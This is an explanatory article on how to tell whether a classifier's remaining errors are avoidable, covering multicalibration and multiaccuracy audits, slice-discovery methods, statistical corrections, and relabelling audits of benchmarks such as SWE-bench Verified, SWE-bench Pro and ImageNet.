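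Suppose again that a model attaches 88% confidence to every answer, and that half the photographs show a cow. In world A, nothing predicts the model's residuals. In world C, they average +0.21 on photographs with a cow and −0.21 on the rest, so a second model that can recognise cows can detect the problem at once. The pattern is less obvious in world B, where brightness predicts the residual. When the model answers "cow", the residual averages +0.12 on clear photographs and −0.38 on dark ones. As before, correcting those probabilities would lower the squared error but not the error rate.

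### Predictable mistakes from a perfect model

A second model can predict where the first will be wrong even when the first has no fault, because some inputs are noisier than others. In world B, half the answers on dark photographs are wrong and none of those on clear photographs are, so a second model can predict that the errors will be on dark photographs, yet no classifier could do better than the first.

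Gollakota, Gopalan and colleagues (2025), in *When does a predictor know its own loss?*, worked out what a second model has to do instead. A model that gives a cow probability $p$ implicitly expects a squared error of $p(1-p)$, which is 0.25 at 50% and zero at 100%. If the true probability is $q$, the average squared error differs from that estimate by

$$\mathbb{E}\big[(Y-p)^2\big] - p(1-p) = (q-p)(1-2p)$$

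A second model can therefore estimate the first model's error better than the first model does only where $q$ differs from $p$. Gollakota and colleagues prove that doing so is equivalent to finding a failure of multicalibration, which requires the first model's probabilities to be calibrated within every subgroup that a chosen class of functions can pick out. In their experiments, the second model's advantage grew with the first model's multicalibration error. *What Does It Take to Build a Performant Selective Classifier?* (2025) states the same result for answers scored as right or wrong.

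The formula has a blind spot at $p = 0.5$, where the right side is zero whatever $q$ is. A model that predicts 50% for every photograph has a squared error of 0.25 on every label, which matches the error its predictions imply, even if all the photographs are clear. Gollakota and colleagues suggest repeating the test with several error measures that have different blind spots.

The second model must also use only the inputs the first one receives. A hospital might predict an X-ray classifier's mistakes from doctors' notes that the classifier never received. Success would show that the notes contain useful information, but the classifier could still be the best possible one for X-rays alone.

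### Groups where most answers are wrong

A model's predicted probabilities can improve without its error rate falling. To show that the error rate can be reduced, the developer needs to find a group of inputs on which some other label is more common than the one the model gives.

With two classes, this leads to a simple rule. The best possible classifier chooses the more probable label for each input, so its chance of being wrong on that input is at most one half. The average over any group of inputs is then at most one half as well. If a model's error on a group is $e_g$ and the group makes up a share $\pi_g$ of the data, reversing every answer in the group would change its error to $1 - e_g$. When $e_g$ is above one half, the reducible error is at least

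$$\pi_g\,(2e_g - 1)$$

Membership in the group must depend only on the input, and the group's error rate must exceed one half by more than chance would explain. Guessing would produce 15 or more errors on 20 photographs only 2% of the time.

In world A, every group that a developer can define from the photographs has an error of about 12%. The worst group in world B is the dark photographs, at 50%. In world C, the photographs where the animal and the ground do not match have an error of 100% and make up 12% of the data, so the formula gives a reducible error of at least 12 points, which is all of it. (The rule judges a model by the recorded labels, so in world D a model that correctly recognises bison would break it.)

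If a group's error is below one half, its errors could be either irreducible or systematic. In world C, error is 12% on photographs with grass and on those without, and also 12% on photographs with a cow and on those without. A developer who split the data by ground or by animal, but never by both together, would see the same figures as in world A.

Globus-Harris, Kearns and Roth (2022), in *An Algorithmic Framework for Bias Bounties*, describe a more general test that also works below one half. They propose paying outsiders to find weaknesses in a model, as software companies pay for reports of security bugs. Each submission must include a group and another model that does better on it. A group with high error would not be enough, because some groups, such as partly covered faces, are simply hard.

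A model is the best possible one if and only if there is no such pair of a group and a new model with lower error on it. The half-error rule is the case where the new model gives the opposite answers. If the group's share is $\mu$ and the new model's error there is lower by $\Delta$, using the new model on that group lowers the overall error by $\mu\Delta$. In world C, the improvements could therefore add up to at most 12 points. In worlds A and B, the organisers' check on held-out data should reject every submission.

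If many people search and a group's error stays high, Globus-Harris and colleagues take this as evidence that the data represent the group poorly. The framework cannot test that directly, because it measures performance only on the source and inputs the developer already has.

### Letting a simple model audit the residuals

Nobody can try every function $g$. Kim, Ghorbani and Zou (2019), in *Multiaccuracy*, restrict the search to a class of functions that a simple learning algorithm can handle, such as linear functions or small decision trees. They call a model multiaccurate if, for every function $c$ in the class,

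$$\big|\,\mathbb{E}[c(X)\,(f(X) - Y)]\,\big| \le \alpha$$

where $\alpha$ is a small tolerance. Their procedure checks this condition and repairs the model at the same time:

1. Take a fresh sample of labelled items and compute the residuals.
2. Fit a simple regression, the auditor, that predicts the residuals from the inputs. Do this for all the items, and again separately for those the original model calls positive and those it calls negative.
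3. If the auditor's predictions match the residuals by more than $\alpha$, shift the model's probabilities to correct for them and start again. Otherwise stop.

The researchers tried the method on a network that classifies faces as male or female. The network had been trained on CelebA, a collection of more than 200,000 celebrity pictures, where its error was 1.6%. The audit used 855 people from a smaller collection balanced by gender and skin colour, and the test used another 415. The auditor did not receive anyone's gender or skin colour as an input. For comparison, the researchers also retrained the network's last two layers on the same 855 people.

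| Group | Share of the data | Error before | After the audit | After retraining |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone | 100% | 9.9% | 3.9% | 2.2% |
| Dark-skinned people | 46.4% | 18.8% | 7.3% | 4.2% |
| Dark-skinned women | 21.4% | 39.8% | 12.5% | 6.8% |
| Light-skinned men | 30.4% | 0.0% | 0.8% | 0.0% |

The half-error rule would not have flagged the error on dark-skinned women, which was below one half, yet most of it was avoidable. As with the refitted last layers, part of the improvement could come from the network guessing one label more often, because everyone in this group has the same correct label. Dark-skinned people of both genders are a fairer test. Their error fell from 18.8% to 4.2%, so apart from sampling error, at least 14 percentage points were reducible.

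The second collection is out-of-distribution, so none of this shows that the network's 1.6% error on CelebA was reducible. Another of their experiments used a single source. A network predicted from census records whether people earned more than $50,000. An audit using data on 3,017 more people lowered its error from 19.3% to 14.7% on a test set of 15,060. The auditor had the same inputs as the network, so more than 4 percentage points of the original error on the training source were reducible.

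In a third experiment, Kim and colleagues invented a disease and used a different formula in each group to decide who had it. Older women, the smallest group in the training data, had the simplest formula but the highest error, 36.8%. The audit lowered their error to 26.5%, so a high error does not mean that a group is hard to predict.

An audit can miss any pattern that is too complicated for the auditor or missing from the auditor's inputs. In world C, an auditor that receives only a description of the ground finds nothing, because the residuals average zero both with grass and without it. An auditor could lack the necessary information in the same way if the developer gives it the stalled model's own internal features. For the faces, Kim and colleagues instead used features from a separate network. An auditor that is too flexible starts to fit noise in the audit data.

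### How much of the predictable part a model captures

An audit can show that something predictable is left, but a developer also wants to know how much. Fudenberg, Kleinberg and colleagues (2021), in *Measuring the Completeness of Economic Models*, propose a scale that runs from a naive rule to the lowest possible error:

$$\text{completeness} = \frac{E_{\text{naive}} - E_{\text{model}}}{E_{\text{naive}} - E_{\text{irreducible}}}$$

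If the naive rule is guessing, which gives 50% error, the stalled cow classifier is 100% complete in worlds A and B and 76% complete in world C.

One of their examples has two yes-or-no inputs, $x_1$ and $x_2$, and a model that predicts $0.5(x_1 + x_2)$. When exactly one input is 1, the true average outcome is 0.5 in the first version of the problem and either 0.1 or 0.9 in the second, depending on which input is 1. The model's squared error is 0.125 in both versions. No model can do better in the first version, but a model that weights the inputs separately reduces the error to 0.045 in the second.

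To estimate the irreducible error, Fudenberg and colleagues used experiments in which many people had responded to the same input. A lookup table predicts the average response to each input, or the most common one, and its error on held-out responses approximates the floor. This is the same idea as collecting repeated labels. They applied it to theories of human behaviour:

| What the theory predicts | Naive error | Theory's error | Irreducible error | Completeness |
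|---|---|---|---|---|
| The sure payment a person values as much as a lottery | 103.81 | 68.43 | 65.58 | 92% |
| The last of eight coin flips that a person makes up | 0.25 | 0.2492 | 0.2441 | 14% |
| First move in a game, no option clearly worse than another | 0.66 | 0.49 | 0.41 | 68% |
| First move in a game, one option clearly better against a random opponent | 0.66 | 0.28 | 0.27 | 97% |

The first two rows use squared error and the last two use error rates. The lottery theory has a large error, but almost none of it could be removed using the same inputs. The 92% is imprecise because the gap of 2.85 between the theory and the floor is smaller than the reported standard errors of 4.18 and 3.00. The theory of made-up coin flips removes only 0.3% of the naive error. Little of that error can be removed because the task is nearly all noise, but the theory still misses most of the predictable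 pattern.

The two rows on games come from the same theory, so completeness depends on which inputs the researchers test. A model can also have high overall completeness but be far from complete on a particular group.

The lookup table needs many responses per input. Without them, a developer can use the error of the best available machine-learning model as an estimate of the floor. That error may be above the true floor, so the result is only an upper limit on completeness. If that model had an error of 10% in world C, the grass model would appear to be 95% complete.

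*Comparing the Empirical Content of Economic Theories* (2026) points out that the measure scores a theory after its parameters have been fitted to the data, so all theories with the same formula and the same range of parameter values get the same score. The paper extends the measure to theories that specify in advance which parameter values are likely.

### Searching for groups that fail

An auditor gives each input a score, but a developer who wants to collect more data needs a description, such as "cows on beaches". Slice discovery algorithms look for groups of similar inputs on which a model often fails.

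*Domino* (Eyuboglu, Varma and colleagues, 2022) first embeds each input with a network trained on pictures and their captions, so that pictures and phrases share one space. It then sorts the inputs into clusters whose members have similar embeddings, the same recorded label and the same model prediction. Finally, it subtracts the average embedding of a cluster's most common class from the average embedding of the cluster, and looks for the phrase whose embedding is closest to the difference.

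In tests on 1,235 combinations of a dataset, a model and at least one known weakness, Domino found 36% of the weaknesses, 12 percentage points more than earlier methods, and gave the exact name in about 35% of cases. On photographs, it did nearly 15 points worse with the classifier's own embeddings than with those of separately trained networks. The gap was much smaller when the weakness came from a shortcut, probably because a model that relies on a feature also represents it.

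One of the three kinds of planted weakness was a group with up to 30% wrong labels, and finding such a group counted as a success. A developer who runs the algorithm on a new model therefore can't tell from the output alone whether the algorithm has found a wrong rule or bad labels.

Yu, Zou and colleagues (2025), in *Error Slice Discovery via Manifold Compactness*, search for one group at a time. They connect each item to its nearest neighbours and give it a weight $w_i$ between 0 and 1. A solver then chooses the weights that maximise

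$$\sum_i w_i\,\ell_i + \lambda \sum_{i,j} w_i\,w_j\,q_{ij}$$

where $\ell_i$ is the model's loss on item $i$, and $q_{ij}$ is 1 if item $j$ is among the nearest neighbours of item $i$ and 0 otherwise. The first sum favours items that the model gets wrong, the second favours items that are close together, and $\lambda$ sets the balance. A limit on the total weight keeps the group small. On a public set of 886 test cases, between 47% and 61% of the ten items that the method ranked highest belonged to the planted group, depending on the kind of weakness. For Domino it was between 36% and 53%.

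They also ran the method on models without planted weaknesses. In photographs taken from cars, it found a group of pedestrians on whom a detector scored 53.8 out of 100, compared with 71.4 overall. The pictures sampled from this group were all taken at night. We can't tell from the score whether the detector is poor at night scenes or some of those pedestrians are impossible to see, as in world B.

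### Groups chosen with the help of the labels

The half-error rule does not apply to another result from Yu and colleagues, in which a network that decided whether people in CelebA had blond hair had an error of 66% on a group of blond people, apparently all men. The algorithm that found this group searched only among people with the label "blond", so the group depends on the label as well as the picture.

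In the earlier example, if 40% of the dark photographs in world B show a cow, the best possible classifier answers "no cow" for all of them. It is wrong on 40% of them and misses every dark cow. An algorithm that can group photographs by label will report "cows in the dark" as a severe failure, although no model can fix it. In world A, such an algorithm could also report the clerk's slips as a failure, by grouping photographs that seem to show a cow but are labeled "no cow".

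Yu and colleagues' pictures hint at this. Among people labelled "not blond", both Domino and a simple ranking by loss picked out women with brown or blond hair, and the researchers attributed the blond examples to label noise.

The developer can drop the label from the algorithm's description and test every input that fits the rest. For the cows, that means all dark photographs, and for CelebA, all men. *What Is Wrong with My Model?* (Yang, Hong and colleagues, 2024) automates this step for text. A developer who suspects that a filter for toxic comments fails on comments about Muslims enters that topic, and a language model classifies each comment as on or off topic. The model is given only the comment, so the resulting group depends on the input alone. It can also find comments that a keyword search would miss, such as ones that mention only Turkey or Saudi Arabia.

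### Do the descriptions hold up?

Johnson, Cabrera and colleagues (2023), in *Where Does My Model Underperform?*, tested whether people can use these algorithms' output to make true statements about a model. They trained a network to detect everyday objects in photographs and showed 15 computer science students groups of 20 pictures, each with one object that the network often missed. The groups came from Domino, from another algorithm called PlaneSpot, or from a random draw of the network's mistakes. For each group, the students described where they thought the network did badly.

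The researchers then looked for up to 40 pictures that fitted each description. They found at least 15 pictures for 136 of the 180 descriptions. They counted a description as correct if the network's accuracy on the matching pictures was at least 20 points lower than on pictures of that object in general.

| Source of the pictures | Correct descriptions | Pictures that fitted the description, out of 20 |
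|---|---|---|
| Domino | 73% | 12.9 |
| PlaneSpot | 49% | 12.8 |
| Random mistakes | 35% | 8.8 |

The descriptions fitted significantly more pictures for both algorithms than for the random mistakes, but only Domino led to significantly more correct descriptions. Descriptions that fitted at least 15 of an algorithm's 20 pictures were correct 60% of the time, about as often as descriptions of the algorithms' groups overall (61%). Three students described each group, and for 75% of the algorithms' groups, at least one description differed from the others.

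Johnson and colleagues attribute the false descriptions to how the algorithms work. An algorithm that looks for high error can pick out just the failures from a group on which the model does no worse than usual. If a network misses 12% of giraffes near trees, the same rate as everywhere else, a set of 20 missed giraffes near trees still looks like a pattern.

Even a correct description of a group on which the network is weak doesn't show that the weakness is avoidable. All the pictures in a group contained the same object, so the study measured how often the network missed it. In some of those pictures, the object may have been too small or too hidden for any model to find.

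### Fresh data and corrected thresholds

Searching many groups for high error rates creates false findings even if every group is defined by the input alone. Suppose a developer in world B checks 1,000 groups of 20 dark photographs, each defined by a different feature such as cloud cover or time of day. The labels are coin flips, so each group has a 2.1% chance of 15 or more errors. About 21 groups will reach that number, and each would seem to prove that some error is reducible.

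*meval* (2025) warns that choosing which subgroups to test after seeing the results amounts to "hypothesizing after the results are known". The remedy is to search for subgroups in one part of the data and test them on another, as *SubROC* (2025) does. On the second part, it compares each group found in the first with 1,000 random groups of the same size and class balance, then corrects for the number of groups tested. Matching the class balance matters because some performance measures change with it even when the model is equally good.

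In the example, the developer would test the 21 suspicious groups on new photographs and divide the usual 5% significance threshold by 21, which gives 0.24%. With 20 new photographs per group, a group needs at least 17 errors to meet this threshold. A group with a true error rate of 80% would have only a 41% chance of reaching 17. With 100 new photographs per group, such a group would almost certainly reach the required 65 errors.

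A fixed division requires the developer to know the number of tests in advance. *Automated Data Slicing for Model Validation* (2018) uses a method called alpha-investing for searches that may go on indefinitely. The developer starts with a budget for false alarms, each test uses part of it, and each discovery adds to it. The developer should therefore test promising groups first, before failed tests use up the budget.

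Newer tools build the separate test into the search. *GH-ESD* (2025) has a language model propose reasons an object detector might fail, then checks each proposal statistically against the detector's errors. *Active Slice Discovery in Large Language Models* (2025) has people mark whether a limited number of examples belong to a suspected group, choosing the examples whose membership a classifier is least certain about. This can be as accurate as marking every example, and it leaves more of the budget for checking the suspected group on new data.

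## Re-checking the labels of the examples models get wrong

A developer can also take the remaining errors one at a time and have people decide the correct label afresh. In the cow example, each model has about 1,200 test errors. Reviewers who see those photographs, but neither the recorded labels nor the model's answers, would reach different verdicts in each world:

| World | Reviewers' verdict on the errors |
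|---|---|
| A, flipped labels | Same answer as the model |
| B, coin flips | Cannot tell |
| C, shortcut | Same answer as the recorded label |
| D, bison labelled "cow", model that recognises bison | Same as the recorded label if they share the clerk's belief, same as the model if they know bison |

Twenty errors would be enough to tell worlds A, B and C apart. Hiding the label and the model's answer from reviewers matters because they may accept a plausible answer if they see one.

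### A coding benchmark that stalled at 81%

SWE-bench Verified is a set of 500 programming tasks. In each task, a model must change the code of an open-source project to resolve a real report of a bug or missing feature. Hidden tests then check whether the change is right, so they serve as the label. Three engineers reviewed every task before the set was released in 2024. By early 2026 progress had slowed, with the best score rising only from 74.9% to 80.9% in six months.

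OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes an audit of 138 tasks (27.6% of the set) that its model o3 had not solved consistently in 64 attempts. At least six engineers reviewed each task independently, and another team checked every flaw they reported. The audit found serious flaws in 82 of the tasks (59.4%). In 49 of these, the tests require a detail that the description leaves open. One task, for example, requires a function called `get_annotation`, but the description never mentions that name. In another 26, the tests check for behaviour that is not in the description, and the other 7 had various faults.

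The 82 flawed tasks are 16.4% of the benchmark. If no model could pass a flawed task and all the unaudited tasks were sound, the highest possible score would be 83.6%. A model scoring 80.9% could then gain less than 3 more points, and about six sevenths of its failures would be irreducible.

That calculation assumes that models fail every flawed task, but OpenAI found that GPT-5.2 had solved 31 tasks that the auditors considered almost impossible. A model that scored 80.9% and solved 31 of the 82 flawed tasks would have solved about 373 of the 418 sound ones and failed about 45, nearly half of all its failures. For the same score and audit, the amount of reducible error therefore depends heavily on how many flawed tasks the model solved.

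### A score above the apparent limit

In April 2026, Anthropic reported that its model Claude Mythos Preview had solved 93.9% of the tasks, averaged over five trials. Even if it solved every sound task, it must have passed about 51 of the 82 flawed ones to reach that score.

Some of the flawed tasks may be hard rather than impossible, since a model can sometimes guess the function name that the tests expect. The auditors may also have been too strict. The research group Epoch AI now marks the benchmark as flawed on its page *SWE-bench Verified*, which also gives an earlier estimate that 5–10% of the tasks are faulty. At that rate, a model could score at most 90–95% without passing any faulty tasks, so it could reach 93.9% without passing many.

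The model may also have memorised answers, because the tasks and their original fixes are public. OpenAI had GPT-5 question three models from different companies about each task for up to 15 turns. For some tasks, all three could reproduce the original fix or specific wording from the description. In one task, the tests require a parameter that the description does not clearly ask for, and GPT-5.2's written reasoning included roughly which software version had introduced it. Memorised details like this help a model predict what the tests will accept, but they aren't programming skill and would not help with a new bug.

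Anthropic had a Claude model compare every solution with the original fix and estimate the probability that it was memorised. Removing the suspicious tasks, which made up 8–15% of each benchmark at the main setting, narrowed Mythos Preview's lead over the earlier Claude Opus 4.6 by at most 3.5 points. The full lead on SWE-bench Verified was 13.1 points, so most of it remained. Anthropic concluded that memorisation does not explain the improvement, although it also saw signs that the model had memorised some of the harder tasks.

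This is good evidence that Mythos Preview is better at programming than its predecessor. It is weaker evidence about the flawed tasks, because the filter measures the gap between models, not how one model passed a faulty test. Someone would have to read its solutions to those 82 tasks to learn how it passed them. Either way, the plateau near 81% was not a limit on the score. Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro both scored within half a point of it, and a later model passed at least two thirds of the tasks that the best of the earlier models failed.

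OpenAI had recommended a harder benchmark, SWE-bench Pro, as a replacement, and then audited that one too. *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* reports that an automated filter flagged 286 of the 731 tasks. A review by AI agents, with a researcher making the final judgement, confirmed 200 of these as broken, and a separate review with five engineers per task confirmed 249. OpenAI estimates that about 30% of the tasks are broken and has withdrawn its recommendation.

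The best score on SWE-bench Pro was 80.3%, but a model could score at most 70% if 30% of the tasks were impossible. Some of the broken tasks are too easy. For 9.4% of the benchmark, the engineers' most common complaint was that the tests check too little, so an incomplete fix can pass. The engineers considered another 24.7% broken in other ways. If all of those were impossible, the highest possible score would be 75.3%, so models must have passed some of them too. Since flaws can raise a score as well as lower it, a developer can't find the reducible error by subtracting the share of bad tasks from the error rate.

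The engineers in this audit reviewed only tasks the filter had flagged. Without some unflagged tasks mixed in, nobody can tell how often the engineers would have called a sound task broken, or how many of the other 445 tasks have faults the filter missed.

### Real failures among the bad questions

When scores on a benchmark reach about 95%, developers often attribute the remaining errors to bad labels and move on to a harder benchmark. Vendrow, Vendrow and colleagues (*Do Large Language Model Benchmarks Test Reliability?*, 2025) tested whether that is justified for fifteen older benchmarks. They gave each question to several leading language models and inspected by hand every question that at least one model got wrong. They corrected wrong answers in the key and removed contradictory, ambiguous or incomplete questions. They call the revised versions "platinum" benchmarks, on which a perfect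 score should be possible.

Three of the fifteen benchmarks show how much the outcome of re-checking can vary. SVAMP and GSM8K contain school math problems, and the Winograd questions ask what a pronoun refers to.

| Benchmark | Questions checked | Removed or corrected | Average errors per model before | Average errors after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SVAMP | 300 | 30 | 18.8 | 4.3 |
| GSM8K | 300 | 27 | 10.1 | 5.2 |
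| Winograd | 200 | 5 | 16.6 | 15.0 |

Bad questions caused about three quarters of the errors on SVAMP and a tenth of those on the Winograd questions. On GSM8K, about half of the errors were real mistakes by the models, even though 9% of the questions were faulty and the average error rate was only 3.4%. The average model gave the recorded answer on all but about five of the 27 faulty questions, so the faulty questions accounted for only about five of its errors. A developer who compared only the two percentages would wrongly conclude that the models had nothing left to learn.

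Some of the real failures followed a pattern. When a question asked which of two events happened second, three models tended to name the first. Vendrow and colleagues generated more questions of this form, and all three models failed on over 85% of them. A version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet sometimes rounded a division up when the result was already a whole number. It did this in 20% of problems where the correct answer was a prime number, and less often otherwise. In both cases the models had learned a wrong rule, which the researchers found only after removing the bad questions. These were the leading models of January 2025, and newer ones may not share the faults.

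Reviewers make mistakes too. Human experts had already reviewed a hundred of the mathematics questions. The two reviews disagreed on one question, where an expert had accidentally replaced a correct answer with a wrong one.

Santhoshkumar (2026), in the speech dataset paper *TamilEOT*, trained a model to judge from the last eight seconds of a Tamil speaker's audio whether the speaker had finished or was only pausing. The first labels came from a rule that marked the speaker as "finished" if the other person then took over, and "unfinished" if the pause fell inside one segment of the transcript. A listener who judged 197 clips without seeing the labels agreed with 95.9% of the "finished" labels but only 44.4% of the "unfinished" ones, because the transcript's segments showed where a transcriber had split the text, not whether a sentence was complete.

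Santhoshkumar then had an AI model that can process audio relabel the whole dataset. Where its label matched the rule's (62.3% of the test clips), 99.3% of labels were right by the listener's judgement, and elsewhere 93.5% were. The weighted average is

$$0.623 \times 99.3\% + 0.377 \times 93.5\% \approx 97.1\%$$

The best trained model had an accuracy of 86.13%, so its measured error was 13.9%. Even if all of the estimated 2.9% of wrong labels counted against it, its true error would still be 11%. If the label errors are independent of the model's, the earlier formula gives a true error of 11.6%. Most of this should be reducible, because the AI labeller heard only the same eight-second clip, so the clip contains the information needed to match its labels.

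The 97.1% comes from one person listening once to each of 197 clips. Santhoshkumar corrected three of the listener's judgements after seven AI labellers all contradicted them, which raised the chosen labeller's agreement by about 1.5 points. Both weaknesses are far too small to explain an 11-point gap.

### What repeated reviews of ImageNet found

*Hard or Mislabeled?* (Guo, 2026) draws on several re-examinations of ImageNet's labels. In 2020, Beyer and colleagues asked people to accept or reject classes that a set of models had proposed for each picture. In 2022, Vasudevan and colleagues found that roughly half of the top models' remaining mistakes were not real mistakes. In 2026, Volkov and colleagues had people mark every noticeable object in all 50,000 validation images from scratch.

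The estimated share of wrong labels depends on the method. It is 11.1% in the 2026 review and 15.7% in the 2020 one, and the two agree on whether a label is right for only 86% of the images. Neither figure includes images that show several objects if the labelled object is one of them. Such images make up another 30% of the total in the 2026 review. A review that relies on classes proposed by models can also miss an error if no model proposed the right class.

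Wrong labels also raise measured error by less than their share of the images. The typical classifier in Guo's study disagreed with the recorded label on 53% of the wrongly labelled images and matched it on the rest. At that rate, 11.1% wrong labels would add about 6 percentage points to its measured error. The classifiers have probably learned some of the labellers' regular mistakes, as in the study by Northcutt and colleagues.

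### Why failures contain more than their share of bad labels

A model that is right about a mislabelled item counts as wrong, so bad labels collect among the apparent errors. Guo measured how strong this effect is by using 103 public classifiers to select images. If $\pi$ is the share of wrong labels in the whole set, $f$ is the share of images that the classifiers all get wrong, and $c$ is the share of the wrongly labelled images that are among them, then the share of wrong labels in the selection is

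$$\theta = \frac{\pi c}{f}$$

One ResNet-50 misclassified a quarter of the ImageNet images, and 28% of those had a wrong label. Only 1,892 images were misclassified by all 66 classifiers trained on ImageNet labels, and 61% of those had a wrong label according to the 2026 review. Each time the set of selected images halved, the share with wrong labels grew by a factor of about 1.4.

An audit of those 1,892 images would therefore suggest that most of ImageNet is mislabelled, when the true figure is closer to one label in nine. It would also miss most of the wrong labels. Solving the formula for $c$ gives 0.61 × 0.038 / 0.111, or about 21%. For the other four fifths of the mislabelled images, at least one classifier's prediction matched the wrong label and was counted as correct.

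Only 11% of the selected images showed a single, correctly labelled object that none of the 66 classifiers recognised in any form. These images are the best candidates for a real failure that all the classifiers share. A less strict selection made real failures easier to find. Guo took the images that at least 50 of the classifiers missed and kept the 444 in which both reviews found only the labelled class. Another 36 models scored only 44% on these 444 images.

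This matters for benchmarks built from the failures of existing models. ImageNet-Hard consists of images that CLIP, a network trained on pictures with captions, could not classify in any of 324 zoomed crops. About half of the images come from ImageNet, and Guo found that for 32% of those, none of the labels the benchmark accepts is correct. A high error rate on ImageNet-Hard is therefore partly due to incorrect labels.

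Correcting only a model's apparent errors can overstate its accuracy, as the best model's results on these images show. On the images that contain at least one ImageNet class, its accuracy with the original labels was 64.3%. The 2026 review found that 26% of its apparent errors were right, and correcting those alone would raise its accuracy to almost 74%. But 13% of its apparent successes named a class that was not in the picture. After both corrections, its accuracy was 65.3%.

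A benchmark built from examples that models get wrong can still have mostly correct labels. People checked the images of ImageNet-A, another collection of model failures, and kept only clear pictures of single objects. In Guo's sample, 10% of ImageNet-A's labels were wrong, about the same as in ImageNet.

Audits of language benchmarks have the same limitation. Vendrow and colleagues inspected only questions that some model got wrong, so their count of faulty questions is a minimum. Zhang (2026), in *MMLongBench-Doc-V2*, corrected 106 of the 1,082 entries in a benchmark of questions about long documents. The errors turned up among questions where one system's confident answer was marked wrong. Zhang notes that the overall error rate is still unknown because nobody has audited a random sample. In about 95 other cases, a capable system disagreed with the recorded answer, but Zhang could not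 prove the recorded answer wrong and left it unchanged.

### When several models reject the same label

If several models give the same answer and it differs from the recorded label, the label may be wrong or the models may share a mistake. Which is more likely depends on how common each is. Let $p_1$ and $p_2$ be the two models' error rates on correctly labelled items and $r$ the correlation between their errors. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, use the standard formula for how often both are wrong:

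$$\Pr(\text{both wrong}) = p_1p_2 + r\sqrt{p_1(1-p_1)\,p_2(1-p_2)}$$

Take a two-class task in which 3% of labels are wrong, close to the average that Northcutt and colleagues found, and two models that are each wrong 10% of the time. If the models do not share the annotators' mistakes, the correlation has a large effect on what their joint rejection of a label means:

| Correlation between the models' errors | Both wrong on a correctly labelled item | Probability that a label both reject is wrong |
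|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.0% | 71% |
| 0.26 | 3.3% | 44% |
| 0.36 | 4.2% | 38% |
| 1 | 10.0% | 22% |

The two middle values come from Gorbett and colleagues, who tested 15 language models on true and false statements, using simple classifiers on each model's internal activations. They found an average correlation of 0.36 for two models from the same family and 0.26 for models from different families. But mixing families only reduced the rate at which both models accepted the same false statement from 9.8% to 8.9%, because the number of shared mistakes depends on each model's error rate as well as on the correlation. Adding more models has limited value for the same reason. Gorbett and colleagues cite a 2026 study by Kohli in which nine leading models, used as judges, provided about as much information as two independent votes.

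Language models also tend to choose the same wrong answer. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared 71 models on four-option multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they picked the same option 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had chosen among the wrong options at random. More accurate models agreed more often, even when they came from different companies.

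Bad labels could produce some of this pattern, because the comparison treats the recorded answers as correct. When a recorded answer is wrong, two models that both give the right answer appear to share an error. Suppose 3% of recorded answers are wrong and the models' real mistakes are independent and evenly spread over the options. Two models with a true error of 30% would then agree on 40% of the questions that both appear to miss, while two with a true error of 7% would agree on 83%. Agreement can therefore rise with accuracy even when the models' real mistakes are independent, so the rise alone doesn't show that better models share more misconceptions.

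*Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) reports that models that missed one of its exam-style questions chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. Shared misconceptions are a better explanation for this than wrong labels. A majority vote of 15 models scored 84.3% and the best single model scored 90.5%, so on at least 6% of the questions the best model gave the recorded answer and the majority did not. If those recorded answers were wrong, the best model would have had to make the same mistakes as the people who wrote them.

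Before sending an item to reviewers, a developer can change the order of the options to see whether a model favors certain answer letters. Ali (2026), in *Where Cross-Question Structure in LLM Errors Comes From*, looked for groups of questions that 24 models tended to get right or wrong together. Apart from overall skill, the largest pattern was a preference for certain answer letters, which came mostly from one small model. A developer can also ask each model about a statement and its opposite, such as "61 is smaller than 72" and "61 is larger than 72". Two models that accept both statements share a mistake, whatever the label. But models that accept only the false statement are as consistent as models that accept only the true one, so passing this check proves little.

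To settle whether a label is wrong, someone has to check the item itself. When seven AI labellers disagreed with the listener on the three Tamil clips, they could all have been making the same mistake, especially since all seven belonged to Google's Gemini family. Replaying the clips showed that the labellers were right. Of the MNLI items that all 100 BERT models got wrong, some had doubtful labels, and the models missed others because they shared a wrong rule.

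### An audit that includes correct answers

To avoid the selection effect, the developer can review a random sample of the apparent successes along with the apparent errors:

1. Draw a random sample from each group and shuffle the two together.
2. Add some control items whose correct labels are already certain, including a few with a deliberately wrong recorded label.
3. Have several people label each item independently. They see what the model saw, but not the recorded label, the model's answer or the group that the item came from. They may answer that they cannot tell or that more than one label is defensible.
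4. For items that they cannot decide, consult a better source, such as a second photograph or a specialist.
5. Compare the new labels with the recorded ones and weight each group by its share of the test set.

Let $m$ be the measured error, and let $b_E$ and $b_S$ be the shares of wrong labels among the sampled errors and successes. With two classes and no ambiguous items,

$$\text{label error} = m\,b_E + (1-m)\,b_S, \qquad \text{true error} = m(1-b_E) + (1-m)\,b_S$$

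The last term is the same in both formulas because a wrong label on an apparent success means that the model was wrong too.

Suppose the cow classifier has a measured error of 12%, and reviewers find wrong labels on 60% of 300 sampled errors and 2% of 300 sampled successes. Then 9.0% of all labels are wrong, and the model's true error is 6.6%. A developer who reviewed only the errors would put the true error at 4.8% and might guess that more than half of all labels were wrong.

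The successes contribute most of the uncertainty because each sampled success represents about 29 photographs, while each sampled error represents four. The 6.6% estimate has a standard error of 0.8 percentage points. Reviewing 100 more successes and 100 fewer errors would reduce it only slightly, so the exact split matters less than reviewing a reasonable number of both. Even if none of 300 sampled successes has a wrong label, as many as 1% of all successes (88 photographs) could still have one.

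The control items show how many wrong labels the reviewers miss. In Guo's audit of the part of ImageNet-Hard that does not come from ImageNet, one person labelled a sample of images without seeing the recorded labels and judged 41% of those labels wrong. Among the controls, the same person missed 4 of 14 labels known to be wrong and rejected no correct ones. Dividing 41% by 10/14, the share of wrong labels caught, gives a corrected estimate of 57%, but with so few controls the plausible range is 40% to 90%.

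AI reviewers are cheaper than human ones but need the same check. Guo had two leading models judge the labels and counted a label as wrong only if both rejected it. The models caught 68% of the wrong labels among ImageNet images that classifiers had misclassified, but only 7% of the wrong labels that the human reviewer had found in ImageNet-A. The reviewers' accuracy on one kind of image did not predict their accuracy on another, so the controls should come from the same source as the items under review.

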